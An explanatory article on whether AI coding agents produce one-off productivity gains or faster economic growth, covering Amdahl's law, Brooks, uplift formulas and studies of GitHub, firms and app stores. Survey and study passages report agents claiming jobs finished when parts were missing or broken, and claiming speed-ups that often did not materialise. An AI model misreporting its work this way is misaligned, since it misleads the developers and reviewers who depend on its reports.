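# AI Coding Agents and Economic Growth: What a Tenfold Cut in Human Effort Changes

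## What separates a one-off gain from faster growth?

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps with little human input. On some programming tasks, these agents cut human effort by a factor of ten or more. A new tool can make a country permanently richer but leave its yearly growth rate the same as before once everybody has the tool. Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about whether coding agents will have only this effect or will also raise the growth rate.

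A programmer who uses an agent describes a change in ordinary language, such as a new payment form for a website. The agent reads the existing code, writes the new part, runs the tests and fixes errors until the tests pass. The programmer then checks the result and asks for corrections. If the job once took ten hours of a person's time and now takes one hour of describing and checking, output per hour of human work on that task has risen tenfold, once. This is a constant-factor gain, a change that multiplies output per hour of human work by a fixed number, however large.

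Cutting a job from ten hours of human work to one doesn't cut its cost tenfold, because someone has to pay for the chips the AI agent runs on. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, the job used to cost $1,000. It now costs $200 if the AI bill is $100, but still $1,000 if the AI bill is $900. A bill that high probably wouldn't last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* on Windows on Theory, estimates that the cost of any given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more a year, though pushing the best models further stays expensive.

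The size of the bill matters because economists measure productivity in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Capital includes machines, buildings and software. In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the example of firms that dig trenches. Alice's firm has ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so the two firms have the same TFP. Carlos's firm has the same number of workers and the same machine as Bob's but digs a mile and a half a day, so its TFP is higher than that of the other two.

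Like Bob's excavator, a coding agent that costs $900 raises labour productivity but not TFP. If the agent costs $100, the firm gets the same software for a fifth of the spending, so its TFP on that job rises fivefold. National labour productivity figures don't separate the two cases, which is why Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that a temporary surge of investment can lift labour productivity and give a misleading signal about the long run.

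### Level effects and growth effects

*On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) distinguishes growth effects from level effects. In an economy growing at a steady rate, a growth effect changes that rate, while a level effect moves the whole path of output up or down without changing the rate.

Lucas's example of a level effect is thrift. A country that saves more buys more machines and ends up wealthier, but in the standard model of growth it does not keep growing faster. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to diminishing returns. If the number of workers stays the same, they are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already run, and one more machine adds very little. Lucas also classed the removal of trade barriers as a level effect. In his example, a country removes an inefficiency that reduces its output by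 5%, which he calls enormous, and the benefit arrives over ten years. That adds only half a percentage point a year to growth, and only for those ten years.

Two hypothetical economies start with an income of 100 and have been growing at 2% a year, roughly the pace of US income per person since 1870. Economy A adopts a technology that makes it permanently 20% richer, with the gain arriving gradually over ten years. Economy B's growth rate instead rises permanently from 2% to 3%.

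| Year | Old trend (2%) | Economy A (20% richer) | Economy B (3% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 146 | 134 |
| 19 | 146 | 175 | 175 |
| 50 | 269 | 323 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 869 | 1,922 |

Economy A's gain adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, because 1.018 to the tenth power is about 1.2. A therefore grows at a little under 4% a year for that decade and then returns to 2%. Economy B overtakes it after about 19 years. After a century, A is still 20% above the old trend, while B is at about 2.65 times the old trend.

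In the table, economy A, which has only a level effect, grows faster than B for the first ten years. Someone comparing their growth rates in year five would wrongly expect A to do better in the long run. A Federal Reserve paper by Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, reported on by Fortune (2025), gives the light bulb as a historical example. Productivity growth rose while the bulb was spreading and faded once the market was full, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. Their central forecast is that generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) will make a noteworthy contribution to the level of labour productivity, within a wide range of possible outcomes.

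A one-off gain is still valuable. People in economy A are 20% richer every year from year ten onwards than they would have been without it, and for almost two decades they are better off than people in B. But small differences in growth rates compound, which is why the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) treats the growth rate of productivity as more important than its level in the long run.

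### Reading the graph

On an ordinary graph, 2% growth is a curve that keeps getting steeper, so any growing economy seems about to take off. Economists therefore plot income on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on this scale, and US income per person since 1870 has followed a nearly straight line.

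On this graph economy A's line climbs more steeply for ten years and then runs parallel to the old trend, a little above it. Economy B's line tilts, and the gap to the old trend keeps widening. Explosive growth bends the line upward, as each year's growth rate exceeds the last. Davidson uses "explosive" for growth above 30% a year, which doubles an economy in under three years; at 3% doubling takes about 23. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add a safeguard to the definition. World output has to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. (A steady 30% would itself be a straight line, only a fantastically steep one. Getting there from 2% takes the bend.)

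*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots several possible paths for US income per person up to 2050. One continues the current trend, and another rises steeply towards a "singularity", in which machines improve themselves and end scarcity. Wynne and Derr find a path between these two more reasonable. It adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which leaves income per person only a few thousand dollars a year above the trend in 2050.

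The same reasoning applies to AI's own progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It found this length doubling about every seven months. Models do worse on messy real work than on tidy tests, but Barak suggests, in the same Windows on Theory post, that the messiness may reduce the task length by a fixed fraction. If so, the line on a logarithmic graph would be lower but just as steep, and the length would keep doubling at the same rate.

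### What "superlinear" means

A gain is superlinear, in the useful sense of the word, if it widens as the economy or its stock of AI grows, so that output rises more than in proportion to the inputs that people can build up. These inputs include chips, machines and AI workers, since a richer economy can buy more of them. They don't include land or human workers, whose number doesn't rise just because output does. People also use "superlinear" more loosely, for any very large gain or for anything that curves upward on an ordinary graph.

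One way to test for it is to imagine doubling everything that can be built up. If output less than doubles, perhaps because the same number of people now have twice the machines to look after, returns are diminishing. If output more than doubles, returns are superlinear. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the loop that follows: more output pays for more inputs, and those inputs raise output by more than their own proportion, which pays for more inputs again. In their notation the economy obeys

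dY/dt ∝ Y^c

where Y is output, dY/dt is how fast it rises and c measures the returns. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, which is proportional to Y^(c−1). When c is exactly 1 the size of the economy drops out and growth is constant. When c is above 1, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

If c = 1.5 and growth starts at 2%, the economy is four times as large after 50 years and growing at 4%. It quadruples again over the next 25 years, reaching 8% growth, and again over the 12.5 years after that. Each fourfold rise takes half as long as the last, so output in the formula becomes infinite in year 100. No real economy can follow the formula that far, but what matters here is that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Economy A's one-off 20% gain would therefore raise the growth rate from 2% to about 2.2%, whereas with c = 1 it would leave the growth rate unchanged.

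A steady run of constant-factor gains produces ordinary exponential growth, though it is easy to mistake for acceleration. Suppose a country makes a 20% gain every ten years, with each invention arriving as the last one finishes spreading. Its income grows about 1.8% a year, which is close to the long-run American rate. If coding agents are just this decade's invention in the run that produced the old trend, they may not even raise income above that trend. Growth speeds up only if the gains get bigger or come closer together.

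In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish fast growth from accelerating growth using an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If each machine builds a fixed number of new ones a year, output grows exponentially, possibly very fast. If research keeps raising that number, the stock of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second, and growth becomes super-exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. Growth has accelerated before, though slowly. By Davidson's account, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the steady growth of the industrial era as one growth regime, a long period with its own typical rate, and see no reason to assume it must last.

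### A kitchen with one oven

Three more ideas explain why a huge gain in one task often turns into a small gain overall. Suppose a bakery's single oven bakes 40 loaves an hour. If the baker buys a machine that shapes dough ten times as fast, the bakery still sells 40 loaves an hour. Baking is the weak link, a necessary task that has not sped up and so limits total output.

The amount the machine saves depends on the cost share of shaping, the fraction of the bakery's total spending that goes to it. If shaping was 30% of costs, making it ten times cheaper saves 27%, and making it free would save 30%. After the first tenfold improvement, shaping is only about 4% of a smaller bill, so a second would save less than 4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses cost shares in a similar way at the national level, weighting the growth of labour and of capital by their shares of total cost when it calculates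 TFP.

How much extra output the bakery could get depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A gas oven and an electric oven substitute well, so σ between them is high. No amount of shaped dough makes up for missing oven time, so σ between shaping and baking is close to zero. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1. For two tasks that each start with half the total cost, the usual formula is

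Y = (½·x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where x and z are the amounts of each task and Y is output. At σ = 1 the formula needs a separate limiting form, in which output is the square root of x times z. If both tasks start at 1 and only x rises, output changes as follows.

| σ | Output when x rises tenfold | Output when x rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
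| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

Much of the argument over AI and growth is about the jump in the last column between 0.5 and 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that σ between the tasks of an economy is well below 1, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the related case of capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek agree that σ between capital and labour is at most about 1 today, and ask what happens if AI pushes it higher.

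Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link in computing. Machines invert matrices (large grids of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Weak links can also move. If the baker buys a second oven, the bakery can turn out 80 loaves an hour, and the limit may become how fast the counter can serve customers or how much bread local people want to eat.

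## If coding takes a tenth of the effort, how much faster is software made?

Writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to find out what the users need, settle on a design, review other people's changes, go to meetings and keep the program running. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 50 of them spent coding, and an agent makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55 hours, 5 for coding and 50 for everything else, so it is finished 1.82 times as fast. Even an agent that coded instantly would leave the other 50 hours of work, so faster coding alone can't make the project more than twice as fast.

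Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and write it as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

where p is the share of the work that speeds up, g is how many times faster that share gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole. As g grows, S creeps towards 1/(1 − p) and never passes it.

In the 1960s many engineers hoped to build faster computers by linking lots of processors together. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on organising data, which seemed to have to be done one step at a time (Amdahl, 1967). He estimated that even if engineers halved this housekeeping, it would limit the gain to between five and seven times. His argument was later turned into a formula, now called Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of the processors and the unfamiliar part of a job,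 which a person has to think through, in place of the housekeeping.

### Brooks and the nine tenths

The computer scientist Fred Brooks applied the same arithmetic to programming in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the work into two kinds. Essential work is deciding what the program should do and how its parts fit together, and it includes specification, design and testing. Accidental work, by which he meant incidental work, is expressing those ideas in a language that a machine can run. Brooks argued that most of the big past gains came from cutting accidental work, and that eliminating the rest would bring a tenfold gain only if it took up more than nine tenths of all effort.

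Brooks doubted that the share was close to nine tenths. Nine years later, in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), he guessed that it was half or less. He called this a question of fact that measurement could settle, and noted that none of his critics had put it at nine tenths. His threshold also applies to a tool that eliminates the work entirely. An agent that makes nine tenths of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole only 5.3 times, and would have to speed up all of the work tenfold to produce a tenfold gain.

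Brooks gave several reasons why the essential part would stay hard. No two parts of a large program are alike, and much of its complexity comes from the arbitrary human institutions and older systems it has to fit. Users keep asking for changes, and software has no natural shape to draw. But he thought the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build, because clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it. He expected little help from artificial intelligence, since the difficulty lay in "deciding what to say, not saying it". He was also sceptical of program verification, which means proving mathematically that code is correct. It took too much labour, and even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

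In 1986, AI meant speech recognition and hand-written rules, but coding agents now do some of the work that Brooks called essential. Developers quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describe agents that plan, write code and review each other's work, and one uses AI to understand a project's background without spending days reading documents. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, surveyed staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of technical respondents' evaluations of an agent, they had used it that week for something other than writing code, such as analysis or planning. So p for a coding agent is larger than the share of the week that people spend typing code. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, rejects the idea of a fixed core of work that no tool can reduce.

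Agents have made less progress in deciding what to build. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and well specified, so a person has done the part Brooks considered hardest before the agent starts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which the company defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge the results.

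Agents also create some essential work. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 41% often had agents report a job finished when parts were missing or broken.

Agents may still help with specification indirectly. Brooks recommended rapid prototypes because clients learn what they want by trying things. If a rough version takes an afternoon to build, a client can try three and pick one, which saves hours of discussion. This is probably the best reason to expect a larger speedup from agents than Amdahl's law implies.

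### Where the freed hours go

Amdahl's law assumes that people go on making the same things in the same proportions. In practice a developer who saves 45 hours can spend them on whatever is now most useful. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who wanted to estimate the output of Anthropic's researchers, uses a formula that allows for this:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the output uplift, or how many times more value a person produces in the same working time. β is the share of working time spent on coding before the agent arrived, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and all other work. The formula assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value and that the agent speeds up only coding.

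When developers can write code g times as fast, the best ratio of code to everything else rises by a factor of g^σ. For a developer who used to split a 40-hour week evenly between coding and other work, with g = 10 and σ = 0.5, the ratio rises by √10, or about 3.2. The developer now codes for 9.6 hours and spends 30.4 on the rest, producing 4.8 times as much code and 1.5 times as much of everything else. Because the two are complements, the extra code is worth much less than its quantity suggests, and total value rises by a factor of 2.3.

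At σ = 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it becomes simply g^β. For a tenfold coding speed-up the results are:

| σ | Uplift if coding was 50% of the work | Uplift if coding was 30% | Coding's share of the week afterwards, if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.37 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 1.58 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.50 | 3.70 | 91% |

Even at σ = 0, software is made somewhat faster, because developers can move from coding to design. Faster shaping sold no extra loaves in the bakery because the dough machine couldn't help with the baking. At σ = 0.5, however good the agent becomes, software can be made at most 4 times as fast if coding was half the work, and about twice as fast if it was 30%.

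Nobody knows σ for a developer's week. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates a σ of 0.25 between AI output at one stage of software production and human effort at the next. If that figure applied to a developer's week, the uplift would be about 2.0 when coding is half the work and 1.5 when it is 30%. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, because a lower value would mean researchers there now spend implausibly little time coding.

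The choice of β matters about as much. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. For ordinary developers, 30% looks safer. Microsoft estimates that writing new code takes roughly 15% of a developer's day across the industry, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending about 11% of the week on coding, 9% on debugging and 12% on communication and meetings. Only 8% of those invited replied, and the company was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact shares may be unusual. At σ = 0, a developer who speeds up only that 11% tenfold gets 1.11 times the output.

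Amdahl's law uses coding's share of working time before the agent arrived, which is easy to confuse with its share afterwards. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours at four times the old speed and spends four hours in meetings. The day now contains 20 hours' worth of old work, a gain of 2.5 times. Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 and g = 4 gives only 1.6, because it assumes that coding filled half the day before the agent arrived. In METR's example, coding fills half the day with the agent but would have taken 16 of the 20 hours under the old methods, so p should be 0.8.

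### Why code and saved hours are poor measures

The gap between 1.6 and 2.5 appears whenever somebody asks developers how much time they save. In another note, METR (2026) separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could now do the work they used to do. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer today's work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value lies between them if people choose their tasks sensibly.

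METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing code. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 (σ = 1), so the split stays even when coding gets faster. If coding becomes ten times faster, the old day's work takes 4.4 hours, an uplift of 1.82. The new day's work would have taken 44 hours by hand, an uplift of 5.5, but its value is only 3.16 times that of the old day's work. An engineer who reports that today's work would once have taken more than five days is therefore right about the time but overstates the gain in value.

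The exaggeration is worst for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them so much easier. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) mention in *Formal Uplift* that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now take minutes, but he had hardly built any before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. In METR's analysis of its own staff, one person looked back on 8 code changes and found that 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI.

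Such tasks do have some value. Kwa points out that if an agent cuts a task from 25 hours to one, and a sensible person still spends that hour on it, the result must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work. That is one twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours of ordinary coding.

Lines of code also overstate value because agents tend to write more of them for the same job. Kwa cites a METR trial in which ten developers' finished changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the models date from early 2025. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. *SWE-chat* (2026) finds that only 59.4% of agent code survives into users' commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. If a team commits ten times as many lines but half of them are padding, it has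 produced five times as much working code, and with σ = 1 and β = 0.5 the uplift drops from 3.16 to 2.24.

Timing tasks can also understate how much an agent helps. Suppose an agent takes an hour to make a change that a developer could write by hand in an hour, but needs only ten minutes of the developer's attention. Measured from start to finish, the change takes just as long with the agent. Yet a developer who runs four agents at once finishes four changes in that hour and has 20 minutes left over. METR (2026) gives this as one reason why its recent timing experiment produced unreliable data.

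METR's analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members counts the time people spent typing instructions, and counts each stretch only once however many agents were running. Estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest savings averaged 2.3 main agents at once, and nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less valuable.

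### Human cost and total cost

The uplift formula includes only people's time. The table below assumes that human hours fall tenfold across a whole project that used to cost 100, and then adds the other costs. This is a larger time saving than Amdahl's law gives.

| Old bill | Staff now | Computing now | Agent fees | New bill | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6.7 |
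| 100 staff | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 50 staff, 50 computing | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 30 staff, 70 computing | 3 | 70 | 5 | 78 | 1.3 |

Output per hour of human work rises tenfold in every row, but the project's cost falls only by a factor of 1.3 to 6.7. Spending on computing that the project needed anyway, such as for training an AI model or running large simulations, limits the saving just as high agent fees do, even if the agent costs very little.

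Agent fees have become large enough to matter. Agarwal and colleagues report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. They also cite a company that doubled its output of code changes while its spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how large the fees were at the start. If they began at 1% of staff pay, the combined bill for staff and AI rose by about 19% for twice the output. If they began at 10%, it rose to 2.7 times its original level.

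Their own data cover 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they spent twice as much as usual on agents. If agent fees are a tenth of pay, doubling them adds 9% to the combined cost of pay and fees, so the extra spending roughly breaks even. If fees are half of pay, doubling them adds a third. These calculations probably understate the agents' value, because commits leave out the analysis and planning that engineers also use agents for, and because the engineers chose when to spend more.

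For this reason METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural scale than time for comparing people with agents. It has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which the two do equally well. Agents are better value than people only below that budget. Toby Ord raises a related worry. If the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, agents are becoming less competitive with people even as they become more capable. This worry applies to the newest models on the longest tasks. A firm that keeps giving agents the same kind of job should pay less over time, because the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling.

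## What have studies of developers with coding agents found?

Amdahl's law implies that a large gain in coding produces a smaller gain in finished software. Demirer and colleagues tested this using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on projects. GitHub records the steps between writing code and publishing a program. Developers bundle their commits into a pull request, a request for others to check the change before it joins the main code. Projects occasionally publish a release, a numbered version for people to use.

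The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made widely available in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs remotely, are given a task and return a pull request. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents between February and December 2025.

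With all three generations together, output rose by these multiples:

| Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Developers often take up a new tool when they are busy, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the busy spell to the tool. Demirer, Musolff and Yang therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed to work without AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They measured the gain over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the early burst of experimenting had passed.

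They also ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, was associated with a 23% rise in commits. Some of the gain measured for agents may therefore reflect a busy period, though the rise with interactive agents was much larger, at 109%.

The multiples in the table add together percentages from different groups of people. The 1.3 for releases combines a 10% rise among adopters of autocomplete with a 20% rise among adopters of interactive agents. Autonomous agents add nothing to that total because they can't publish releases themselves. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. That difference may reflect who picked each tool as much as the tools themselves.

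Each figure is also an average of individual percentage gains, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 12% more. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Total work on GitHub has therefore probably risen by less than these averages.

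Padded code could explain part of the seventeenfold rise in lines, but it can't easily explain the decline at later stages. The same decline appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

### Where the gain gets lost

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh effort, such as checking, testing and coordinating. If the earlier stage produces A times as much while the fresh effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

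G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage, the percentage rise in this stage's output when the earlier stage delivers 1% more. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the earlier stage's output and the fresh effort. Demirer and colleagues assumed that θ and σ are the same at every stage and chose the values that best reproduced the decline for autocomplete, which, unlike the other two tools, helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

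Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The model predicts that this multiplies the number of files by (0.25 + 0.75 × 3.28^−3)^(−1/3) = 1.54, and the measured figure was 1.51. Replacing 3.28 with 1.54 in the formula gives the prediction for commits, and each later prediction is calculated from the previous one in the same way. The last column below applies the formula to an unlimited supply of free code.

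| Stage | Measured with autocomplete | Model, same gain in lines | Model, unlimited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 | no limit |
| Files | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In this model, autocomplete had already captured nearly all the gains available from faster code-writing alone. Releases rose 20% with interactive agents, compared with the 9% the model implies if the agents had only produced more lines of code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to help at later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer.

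The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate based on two numbers fitted to five measurements of a 2022 tool. The model also holds people's effort at the later stages fixed. A developer who saves time on coding can spend some of it on review, as the uplift formula allows, so the last column is probably too pessimistic.

### More apps and the same amount of use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though the rise started before agents arrived. New apps on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs,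 did not accelerate in the same way.

Use did not rise along with the number of new apps. They measured use by adding up the ratings (at Apple) or downloads (at Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, this total was roughly flat at Apple and Google Play and kept falling at Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

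Demirer and colleagues see two possible explanations. The extra apps may not be very good, because agents make it easier to publish an app but someone still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before but share the same audience, because people's attention and the places in a store's search results are limited. The data can't separate the two. Agents that test and polish could fix a quality problem, but better coding agents would add very little if the problem is limited attention.

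They also conclude that the new apps have not helped users find something that suits them better, since a growing share attract almost nobody. This seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may also have switched to an app they like more without changing total use. The data on agents cover barely a year, which is a short time for new software to find its users.

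### Inside companies

The GitHub data cover public projects, and app stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers some of this missing software. It uses records on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because legal and security approval takes longer at some firms than at others, so the paper compares early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

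After a firm adopted agents, its engineers produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. These gains are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who rarely use the tools. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms marked as complete in their planning software. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount, and the results rule out an increase above 12%. Tasks did not get bigger either, judging by a model that predicts how long each would take an engineer.

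In these firms, the gain stays about the same size from lines of code through pull requests, then shrinks. Chen and Stratton attribute the drop to code review, which took longer, with more comments and more changes sent back for revision.

One mid-sized business-software firm doubled its merged pull requests per developer, meaning code changes accepted into the main code after review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to reach that goal within a year, and the firm paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total.

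It is uncertain how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026. It could come from AI that the whole firm shared, such as automatic reviewers, or from something else. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although developers with more work to do may use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

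Claude Code spending rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. For an engineer who costs the firm $15,000 a month, $856 adds about 6%. That is a good bargain for 50% more pull requests if the extra ones are worth about as much as the old ones.

### Is the extra code worth anything?

He and colleagues checked whether developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features per developer roughly doubled, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it likely that people did more work, but He and colleagues say the checks don't show what the added code is worth.

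A steady revert rate doesn't show that the added work was useful either. Teams revert a change when it visibly breaks something, but a feature that nobody wants can stay in the program for years. Bug fixes also rose faster than all pull requests, by 2.6 times against 1.8, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI code. If many were new, part of the doubling is repair work. The study has no figures on customers or revenue.

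By the end, merged pull requests had also received less human review. The firm's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

Agents may not be the whole reason for this. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers on projects where agents submit code with 228 on projects where they don't. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. (Some developers in the second group may well have used AI that left no trace, which would blur the comparison.)

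*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested value more directly, by checking whether agents' changes made software faster, as the agents had said they would. Of 30 such merged changes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The sample is small, but claims about speed are among the easiest to check, and only 11% of the agents' speed fixes in the wider sample came with a performance test.

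Agent code does better on maintenance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days. Agent code had fewer warning signs of security problems than human code, and no agent's code needed more upkeep per line. Teams reverted Codex's changes at half the human rate and those of Devin, another coding agent, at 1.3 times the human rate. But if agents write more lines than humans for the same job, their code would need more total upkeep even at the same upkeep per line.

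### METR's trials and survey

None of the studies of output described so far assigned AI tools at random, so each relies on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have carried on as before. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

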